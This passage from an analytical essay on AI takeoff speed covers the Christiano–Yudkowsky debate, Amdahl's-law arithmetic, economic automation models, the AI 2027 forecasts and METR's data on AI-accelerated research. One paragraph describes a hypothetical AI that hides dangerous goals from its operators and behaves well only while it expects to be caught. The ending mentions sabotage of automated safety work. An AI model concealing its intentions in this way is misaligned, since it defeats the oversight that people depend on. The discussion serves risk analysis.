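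Yudkowsky replies that evolution wasn't selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also build a reactor. So a fairly small change to a brain must be able to add many abilities at once, and AI developers might find a similar change.

That is good evidence that such a change exists. It is much weaker evidence about how many half-useful designs developers would find on the way, because evolution was not a search for them. The change in the brain also didn't produce reactors by itself. People with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone built one, because they first had to accumulate language, writing and science. AI gets much of that knowledge from its training text before it becomes general. This makes the last ability less of a switch, since part of what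 set humans apart is already in use, but it also means a newly general AI could skip the long wait.

Yudkowsky's other precursors are a mixed group:

- No cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions, and no company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas is worth a tenth of Amazon. But people want the currency that others accept and the shop that stocks everything, so the winner in these markets can take nearly all the business with a small advantage. That says little about ability.
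- The first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction was almost able to do so an hour earlier, and was no use to anyone. This is a true threshold, since the reaction dies out just below it and grows just above it. Its closest counterpart in AI is a system that improves itself.
- AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, wasn't accurate enough to replace other methods, and AlphaFold 2 was. This is the most like a last missing skill. Someone who needs a certain accuracy gets nothing from a program that falls short of it. But different users need different accuracies, so across a whole economy many small switches flip at different times.

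Examples chosen by one side of a debate can't show how common switches are. When AI Impacts searched the history of technology more widely, it found few large jumps.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which measures of AI progress should rise smoothly. Astral Codex Ten quotes Gwern's objection that a language model can get steadily better at predicting text, but no one can tell from its score when it will become useful. Christiano answered that he would make the same gradual forecasts about money earned, jobs done or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose.

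### What happened to programming

Christiano and Yudkowsky's conversation in September 2021 included a forecast that can now be checked. Christiano called OpenAI's new programming model, Codex, "still not useful" and expected a series of slightly better assistants that would greatly speed up programming before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expected "various jumps" in its capability.

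By early 2026, METR was struggling to find programmers for an experiment that made them do half their tasks without AI, even though it paid $50 an hour and let them choose the tasks (METR 2026). Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. Programming assistants had become very useful while still lacking several human abilities, as Christiano had predicted.

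The timing at Anthropic looks a little more like a switch. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although engineers had chatbots to suggest code for part of that time. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions across. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts the amount at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

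Output rose sharply around the time people stopped pasting code and error messages back and forth. The models also got much better over the same period, so some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. Still, the rise took more than a year, and lines of code exaggerate the gain. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

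### The arithmetic of the last step

Christiano also claimed that by the time people leave a process entirely, they will be improving it only modestly, so their departure won't sharply increase output. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about research. Before a breakthrough needs no human labour, there will be a time when it needs only 0.001 hours.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows when this is true. It gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process:

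speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that part. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster than before.

| AI's speed advantage | 90% automated | 99% automated | 100% automated | Gain from the last 1% |
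|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 | 1.02 times |
| 100 times | 9 | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
| 10,000 times | 10 | 99 | 10,000 | 101 times |

When people still do 1 percent of the original work, automating it raises output by only 2 percent if AI is three times as fast as they are. If AI is 10,000 times as fast, the earlier automation has already raised output 99-fold, and the last step multiplies that by 101. In general, going from a share *p* of the work automated to full automation multiplies output by *p* + *s*(1 − *p*), where *s* is AI's speed relative to people. The last step is a big jump only if *s* is much larger than 1/(1 − *p*), which is 100 in this example.

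Christiano's claim therefore depends on the human share of the work shrinking as fast as AI's advantage grows, so that the last step is never large. If humans do 0.1 percent of the work and AI has a 100-fold advantage, automating the remainder adds only 10 percent to output. But if the human share stays at 1 percent while the advantage grows from 100 to 10,000, the last step multiplies output by 100 instead of doubling it. The last skill works as a switch only if AI already has a large advantage in the other skills and something delays the last one.

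Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up every part of research except the journal editors. Christiano said that he meant the output of the whole system, bottlenecks included, and that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept that output from rising.

Bottlenecks of this kind are easy to find. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), points out that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is named after the same problem. It followed one group of developers for 28 months, by the end of which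 AI tools wrote most of their code.

### When people can change how they work

Amdahl's law accounts for people moving to the remaining work. If a researcher spends half the day programming and programming becomes instant, the researcher can spend the whole day on the other half and finish twice as much. But the law assumes that each project still needs the same amount of code and thought as before. In practice, the researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

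Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value of zero means a fixed recipe, and higher values mean easier replacement. Kwa uses a formula that includes it, which in the notation above is:

speed-up = [(1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law. The next table shows the results for higher values of σ when AI does 99 percent of the original work.

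| σ | Speed-up at 99%, AI 100 times faster | Gain from the last 1% | Speed-up at 99%, AI 10,000 times faster | Gain from the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2 times | 99 | 101 times |
| 0.25 | 70 | 1.4 times | 409 | 24 times |
| 0.5 | 84 | 1.2 times | 2,525 | 4 times |
| Close to 1 | 95 | 1.05 times | 9,120 | 1.1 times |

Modest flexibility makes the last skill work much less like a switch. With σ at 0.5, even a 10,000-fold advantage leaves only a fourfold gain from the last skill, because people have already rearranged their work to use much more of what AI does efficiently.

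The best evidence on σ comes from programming, and it conflicts. Kwa starts from the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time writing it. If research required code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could have used at most twice as much code, because spending all their time on the other work would only double it. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that code can partly substitute for other work. Kwa concludes that σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that AI makes programming more than 23 times faster per hour and that researchers now spend less than 17 percent of their time on it. For values from 0.5 to 2, the formula implies that a researcher's total output has risen about 2.8-fold. Kwa's best guess is 2.5-fold, because AI probably helps less with the most important code.

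*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) puts the elasticity between AI-written code and human review at only 0.25. With that value in Kwa's formula, programming would have to be about 270 times faster per hour to explain an eightfold increase, which is hard to believe. Both figures may be right, because they describe different pairs of activities. Every piece of code needs review, while a researcher can more freely substitute between coding and thinking or writing. Kwa's estimate could also be too high, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people ask it for things they would never have made by hand, such as a diagram of a project's task dependencies. Neither estimate comes from a job that was 99 percent automated, where the last 1 percent could be the part that nothing else can replace.

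AI can also substitute one of its abilities for another, as chess programs did when they relied on search instead of intuition. A research agent with mediocre judgement might likewise try every promising idea and keep what works. This is only possible when attempts take little time and money and failures are easy to recognise. An agent can run a thousand versions of a program overnight, but it can't run a thousand ten-year drug trials. A substitute can also work almost all the time and then fail completely, as happened when a top Go program lost to an amateur. Where substitution works, AI can use its other strengths before it gains the missing skill, so gaining that skill produces a smaller jump in ability.

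### Weak links in the economy

Economists who study automation often call a hard-to-replace task a weak link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 between the tasks in an economy. They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at a third of the economy, including everything people now do at computers, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by less than a fifth. If the freed workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by nearly 80 percent at the same elasticity.

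Jones and Tonetti find that replacing a worker with a machine does not itself raise productivity. A company makes the switch when the machine becomes cheaper for that task, and at that moment the two cost the same. Large gains come afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950.

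The same reasoning applies to the last task, and it strengthens Christiano's case. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that automating some tasks raises the value of the bottlenecks that remain. When everything else is nearly free, a company will pay a great deal for a slow, mediocre machine that relieves the last bottleneck rather than wait for one that matches a person in quality and cost. Machines may therefore do much of the work for years before they reach human level.

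In the long run, the last weak links still matter enormously. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures, in which 3 percent of tasks always need people, no task does after some date, or the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero. If machines improve at their historical pace, the three are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If machines improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth accelerates without limit and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Income becomes infinite only when the last weak links are gone, but growth speeds up for decades beforehand. Even in the faster simulation, machines gain on people by only 9.5 percent a year at each task. The length of software tasks that AI can do has recently grown about tenfold a year. That is a different measure, but it suggests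 that past machines may be a poor guide to how fast AI will improve.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects the large gains to come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. There may be no identifiable last weak link. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that even in an economy heading for full automation, the share of tasks done by people eventually declines as a power law. Under the simplest power law, a share of 10 percent after ten years would still be 1 percent after a hundred.

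### Smooth improvement and sudden reorganisation

Some of the same economists also find that companies automate tasks in groups. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker who loses one task can concentrate on the others and do them better, so a company may have to automate several tasks together or none. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reaches a similar result for jobs in which people learn by doing. Automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest, but automating the remaining tasks adds more.

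Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work done in a fixed order of steps. A person has to check AI's output, but only at the end of each unbroken run of AI steps. In an invented example, a job has five steps that each take a person an hour. AI is unreliable at the third step but does the others instantly and perfectly, and checking a run takes half an hour. If a person does the third step, there are two runs to check, and the job takes two hours. If AI does every step and retries after each failure, the time depends on how often it gets the third step right.

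| AI's success rate on the third step | Time if AI does everything | Best plan | Time with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 hours | Person does the third step | 2 hours |
| 25% | 2 hours | Either | 2 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | AI does everything | 1 hour |
| 100% | 30 minutes | AI does everything | 30 minutes |

Until AI's success rate at the third step reaches 25 percent, improving it saves no time. Above 25 percent, the company reorganises the whole job, even though a person would still do the third step faster on its own until AI's success rate reached 50 percent. The last skill then cuts the total time from two hours to 30 minutes, a fourfold gain, although the third step was only a fifth of the original work. If the weak step had come last instead of in the middle, the gain would have been threefold, because there would have been only one run of AI steps to check from the start.

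Demirer and colleagues find signs of this pattern in real workflows. AI does steps in consecutive blocks more often than expected by chance, and is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighbouring steps.

So the last skill can be worth far more than its share of the work, which favours Yudkowsky. But the job takes two hours both just before and just after the reorganisation. If a company always picks the cheapest plan, and the cost of each plan changes smoothly, the company's cost changes smoothly too. Who does the work can therefore change suddenly without a jump in how much gets done. For output to jump, AI's success rate on the missing step has to jump, or something has to keep the company from using AI until long after it was worthwhile.

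### What people can borrow from AI beforehand

How much the last missing ability adds also depends on what kind of strengths the AI already has. It adds less if people can already draw on those strengths by using the AI as a tool. A doctor who consults a system that has read every medical journal already gets most of the benefit of its reading, so the first AI doctor that can work alone will add little in that respect. Engineers can likewise benefit from AI's ability to search through possibilities by asking it for a thousand designs and choosing from the best ten.

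People can't use an AI's speed in the same way, because work that has to wait for a person's approval goes no faster than the person reads. Copying is also hard to use fully, since a company can run another thousand copies of an AI but can't copy the experienced employee who supervises them. Speed and copying are the advantages that could make *s* very large, and they can be fully used only once the work no longer needs the person.

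Even so, a company can run only as many copies as its chips allow. If its staff can supervise a thousand copies, it has little reason to pay for enough chips to run a million. When it stops needing supervisors, it will still have only the chips it had before, and expanding will take as long as building or renting more. AI developers are an exception, because they own huge numbers of chips for training new models and could use them to run copies of a finished one instead. The companies most likely to build the first general system are therefore also the best placed to get a sudden gain from it.

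### Where a switch is still likely

Christiano himself thought a very rapid change was likely if people refused to use AI, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. Suppose a law requires a human signature on every decision, and while it is in force AI's speed advantage over humans grows from 100-fold to 10,000-fold. Repealing the law would let people use all of that added speed at once. Yudkowsky expected regulation to have roughly this effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, he seriously suggested that the world might end while ordinary people were still waiting for permission to own driverless cars. Cities have since allowed driverless taxis, and programmers adopted AI without asking a regulator, so the barriers have been lower than he feared in at least some fields.

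An AI's behaviour could also change suddenly, regardless of its productivity, even if the ability to conceal intentions improves steadily from one system to the next. Yudkowsky considers an AI with dangerous goals that can hide 95 percent of its intentions from the people running it. It would behave well because it would expect to get caught, but an AI confident of hiding everything might act on those goals. The economic models don't rule this out, because they assume that machines simply do the work they are given.

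Some harms don't require the last missing skill. Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. A system can't run a bank alone if it lacks any of the many abilities the job takes. But breaking into a bank's computers takes fewer abilities, and a human criminal can supply any that the system lacks. An AI that is superhuman at programming and poor at everything else is therefore already dangerous, however far it is from gaining the last skill.

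## What changes if AI research is automated before other work

An AI that became good at AI research before most other things would speed up its own development while it still had large gaps in its other abilities. Order matters most in this case. When every ability grows at the same steady rate, the mean surplus is the same whichever ability comes first, but early skill at research can change those rates. The effect on the surplus depends on which abilities speed up.

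### A speed-up in the five-ability example

In the five-ability example, each ability improves by 0.5 SD a year, and learning on the job reaches human level last, in 2031. Suppose AI takes over much of AI research in 2028, when learning on the job is still 1.5 SD below human level, and every ability then improves three times as fast. Learning on the job reaches human level in 2029 instead. The mean surplus is still 2.6 SD, as it would be with any uniform speed-up.

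The surplus does change if some abilities speed up more than others.

| What speeds up from 2028 | Learning on the job reaches human level | Mean surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2031 | 2.6 SD |
| All five abilities, threefold | 2029 | 2.6 SD |
| The four leading abilities threefold, learning on the job twofold | Mid-2029 | 3.2 SD |
| Only the four leading abilities, threefold | 2031 | 5.0 SD |
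| Only learning on the job, threefold | 2029 | 1.8 SD |

If the four leading abilities speed up by a factor *m* and learning on the job by a factor *k*, the mean surplus in this example is:

1.4 + 1.2 × (m/k)

Only the ratio of the two factors matters. Just doubling the growth of the four leading abilities would raise the mean surplus to 3.8 SD.

Automating AI research first could widen or narrow the gap between a system's strongest and weakest abilities. Automated researchers can test many ideas when each experiment takes an hour and ends in a score. But testing whether an agent can learn a job over three months may take three months, however many researchers there are. In that case, progress on the strongest abilities would speed up more, and the first general system would be further above human level. A company could also assign its automated researchers to whatever was holding its systems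 back. If they succeeded, the first general system would be closer to human level than without them.

Even a speed-up that affected every ability equally would shorten any period of roughly human-level AI. If the weakest ability improves by 0.5 SD a year, it takes four years to rise from the human average to 2 SD above it. Tripling that rate cuts the time to 16 months.

### Davidson's gap between 20 and 100 percent

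In 2023 Tom Davidson, of the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model of what happens when AI begins to help with AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model ranks AIs by the computing power needed to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. AIs that rank higher can do more jobs. Davidson mainly wanted to know how much further up this scale an AI that can do all human jobs is than one that can do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value.

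Davidson estimated that going from AI that can do a fifth of all jobs to AI that can do all of them would take between 10 and a billion times as much computing power, most likely about 10,000 times. The evidence was thin. The brains of more and less able people differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, which suggested a small gap. But GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power as GPT-3, and the step from a fifth of all jobs to all of them seemed bigger than the step between those two models.

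The median forecast was that AI would cross the gap in about three years and be significantly superhuman within another year. Two kinds of feedback speed up the crossing. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research.

Davidson gives an example of why the last part could go so quickly. Doubling the quality of AI software took about 40,000 researcher-years at the time of the report, and might take 4 million by the time AI could do everything, because the easy discoveries would be gone. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. A company that had just trained this AI could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the computing power it used for training, and they would double the quality of the software in about a month.

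Davidson's gap also has implications for the surplus. If the gap is four factors of ten, AI improves by twice the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 between being able to do a fifth of jobs and being able to do all of them. Feedback shortens the three years but doesn't change the four factors of ten, just as a uniform speed-up in the five-ability example changes when the first general system arrives but not how far above human level it is. A gap of one factor of ten would fit the colleague picture much better, and a gap of nine would make that picture very implausible. But because Davidson's model puts every ability on one scale, it can't represent automated research speeding up mathematics but not learning on the job.

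The model's dates are now outdated. With Davidson's own settings, it predicted human-level AI in about 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that correcting for this moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar but later model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. Davidson's model and GATE both use a comparison with the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs. AI Futures Project thinks this is no longer the best approach, because researchers can now extrapolate from what AI systems do.

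### The milestones of *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company during 2027, then all the AI research, and becomes superintelligent before the year ends. The first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which is as good as the company's best programmer but 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every programmer at the company. The group's later model has a less demanding first milestone and adds new ones.

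| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Coding, so well that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for it |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, with judgement that matches the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the top human experts |
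| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice the gap between the best and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

These definitions convert roughly into the units of the surplus. If the best person at a task is 3 SD above the median professional, a top-expert-dominating AI has a capability floor of about +3 SD and a superintelligence a floor of about +9 SD. The first three milestones don't cover abilities outside AI research. The first system at human level in everything could therefore arrive at any point before top-expert-dominating AI, even before the automated coder. The expected sequence, though, is coding, then research, then everything else.

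The model has three main inputs. The first is coding, which determines how quickly a company can set up experiments. The second is "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The third is the computing power available for experiments.

AI Futures Project now forecasts when the automated coder will arrive mainly by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated the current speed-up at 2 times. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028.

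How long the later stages take depends mostly on how fast research taste improves. AI Futures Project reports that when Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, changed only Kokotajlo's value for that rate, replacing it with a lower one, the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 1 year to 1.75 years.

The group also asks whether AI's contribution to research would double faster and faster if only research taste improved. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling then takes 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the original *AI 2027* forecast, any number of doublings fits into 20 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, five doublings take 3.7 years. The 2025 version of the model had a median of 1.2, with a 38 percent chance of a value below 1. In practice, growth in computing power and better coding would speed up the doublings somewhat. In August 2026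 the group added a delay to the model because a company has to train a new system before it can benefit from most software improvements. The delay made very fast outcomes less likely.

The weakest part of the model for estimating the surplus is the step from AI research to everything else, which the group says it calculates very roughly. Kokotajlo did discuss which ability is most likely to come last. In late 2025 he considered learning on the job and learning from small amounts of data especially plausible limits of current methods, but he was not sure that automating AI research required either. He thought large collections of files and regular updates to a system's weights might be good enough substitutes, and that the missing breakthroughs would soon follow once research had accelerated.

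If Kokotajlo is right, automated research speeds up the last ability at least as much as the others, and the mean surplus in the five-ability example is at most 2.6 SD. But the surplus would still be large, and the weakest ability would soon rise well above human level too.

### How much faster AI research has become

The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain it.

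Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

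Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more than two times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, goes through the arithmetic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that better software is only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. To double the total, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Research labour, in turn, is only one input to better software, because researchers also need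 computing power to test their ideas. If the two inputs matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each:

software progress = √(labour × experiment computing power)

With no extra computing power for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the research speed-up, so making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate.

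The figures in those reports are much higher than earlier ones. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR suspected that even these figures were too high. The two groups are different, and Anthropic's staff use newer internal models, so both sets of figures could be accurate. But people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and an informal estimate of 12 times only weakly supports a calculation that could easily have given 5 or 20.

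Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", defined as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR more cautiously finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

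METR's finding concerns well-defined tasks, so it is much weaker evidence about judgement, lasting memory or learning a job. If the leading abilities in the five-ability example now grow twice as fast and the last one grows as before, the mean surplus is 3.8 SD. If all five now grow twice as fast, it stays at 2.6 SD. An index made from tests that already have good scoring can't distinguish these two cases.

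### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment persuaded the *AI 2027* forecasters that they had been too cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance by November 2026. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

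They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
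| Use a simple model by Davidson, which assumes that software progress can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most of them use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic and its staff. If progress has actually accelerated 1.4-fold, as METR estimates when it includes all developers, and AI again causes 80 percent of the acceleration, AI has sped up progress about 1.3-fold rather than 1.7-fold. The smaller speedup would have surprised the forecasters much less, and the last date in the table in particular would no longer follow.

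The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder, an earlier milestone, was mid-2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group deserves credit for responding to evidence, but a forecast that can move by five years in eleven months may move again. A simpler model, published in February in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gave a later date. It doesn't treat coding and research taste as separate skills, so it can't be used to estimate how long one would take to follow the other.

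The forecasts imply that AI research will be automated very shortly before everything else. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI has roughly even odds of arriving by the end of that year, the interval between them is months in many of the futures the group considers likely. The capability floor might then rise from below the average person to the level of top experts in less than a year. In *AI 2027*, the whole sequence from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that at that pace the sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

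### Computing power for experiments

AI can multiply research labour quickly, but experiments also need chips. Sceptics of Davidson's model imagine that the first few thousand AI researchers do all the work that doesn't require a long training run or a new chip factory, and the remaining millions sit idle. Cotra's square-root formula has no such limit, since enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. Davidson used a formula with stronger bottlenecks. With labour and experiments as two equally important inputs, it is:

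software progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L and C are labour and computing power relative to their starting levels, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson set ρ at −0.5, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67, based on similar cases in economics. The table shows how much faster software improves if labour grows while computing power for experiments stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | Square-root formula | Formula with ρ = −0.5 |
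|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 3.9 times |

With ρ at −0.5, no amount of labour can make software improve more than four times as fast, whereas the square-root formula allows it to improve a hundred times as fast. At the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra infers for Anthropic, the square-root formula gives a speedup of 3.2 and the other gives 2.3. Cotra's own range for the speedup is two to three, so the evidence fits either formula, but their predictions differ enormously for larger increases in labour. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though a severe one could still appear later.

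More computing power for experiments may already explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but the budget for experiments is separate. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Making software improve 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labour if research computing power stayed on its old path, but only three times as much if it also doubled relative to that path.

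After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. AI may have caused the rest indirectly, if the chips were worth buying only because AI made the researchers faster. But a company can't keep doubling its supply of chips as easily as it can copy a program. If research labour and chips have to grow together, research will accelerate less than the labour figures alone would lead us to expect.

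A shortage of chips would slow research on every ability, so by itself it would affect when the first general system arrives more than how far above human level it is. The system would be further above human level if the shortage slowed research on the last ability most. That might happen, because an experiment in which an agent works at a job for months uses a lot of computing power to produce a single result, and a company short of chips could get many results about mathematics with the same computing power.

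### Research that comes with a score

Automated researchers already do well when a problem has a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable. The best methods worked for all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

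In the same study, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point didn't help them. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had to submit a method in one shot, while the agents' results are the best of their attempts. The result shows that agents can find good solutions by trying many and measuring each one, not that their first ideas are better than a researcher's.

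Researchers hoped to use roughly human-level systems for safety work. Some of that work apparently doesn't need a general system, so some of the benefit could come even if there is never a period of human-level AI.

### Deciding what is worth trying

Agents have more trouble when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

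With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time. So the August result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November results don't prove that newer models are worse. They do suggest that a year of rapid progress on scored tasks has not carried over to this one. The task is also hard, since experts disagree about nearly a quarter of the pairs.

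*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the research judgement of six AI models. The models read the literature of four research fields up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers published in those fields in 2026. The models chose the same problems and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches.

That alone would not be a failure, because a brilliant researcher might also do something nobody else was doing. But when experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so these ideas seem to have been wrong rather than ahead of their time.

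Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project cites one result on the other side, preliminary findings from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But those tasks had checkable answers, and choosing the next experiment when the result will soon be known may be a different skill from judging a year-long research plan. AI may reach human level at the two skills years apart. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's objection to relying on checkable tasks applies here too.

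The forecasts of November 2026 depend heavily on which of these skills matters more. In the runs where the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027, AI typically already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is consistent with P-Zero's findings but not with the *TASTE* results. If the harder kind of judgement lags, people will still have to choose the research directions, and by Amdahl's law their share of the work will limit how much the whole process can speed up. Meanwhile, the surplus in coding and mathematics would keep growing.

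Poor judgement could also cause research to go wrong without anyone noticing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a company that uses each generation of AI to make the next one safe. Even if no AI sabotages the work, some tasks have no clear criteria and are hard for people to supervise, so the results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents catch. The company would then train a more capable system, wrongly believing it was safe. Automated research on well-measured abilities makes this more dangerous because the next system arrives sooner, leaving people less time to find the error.
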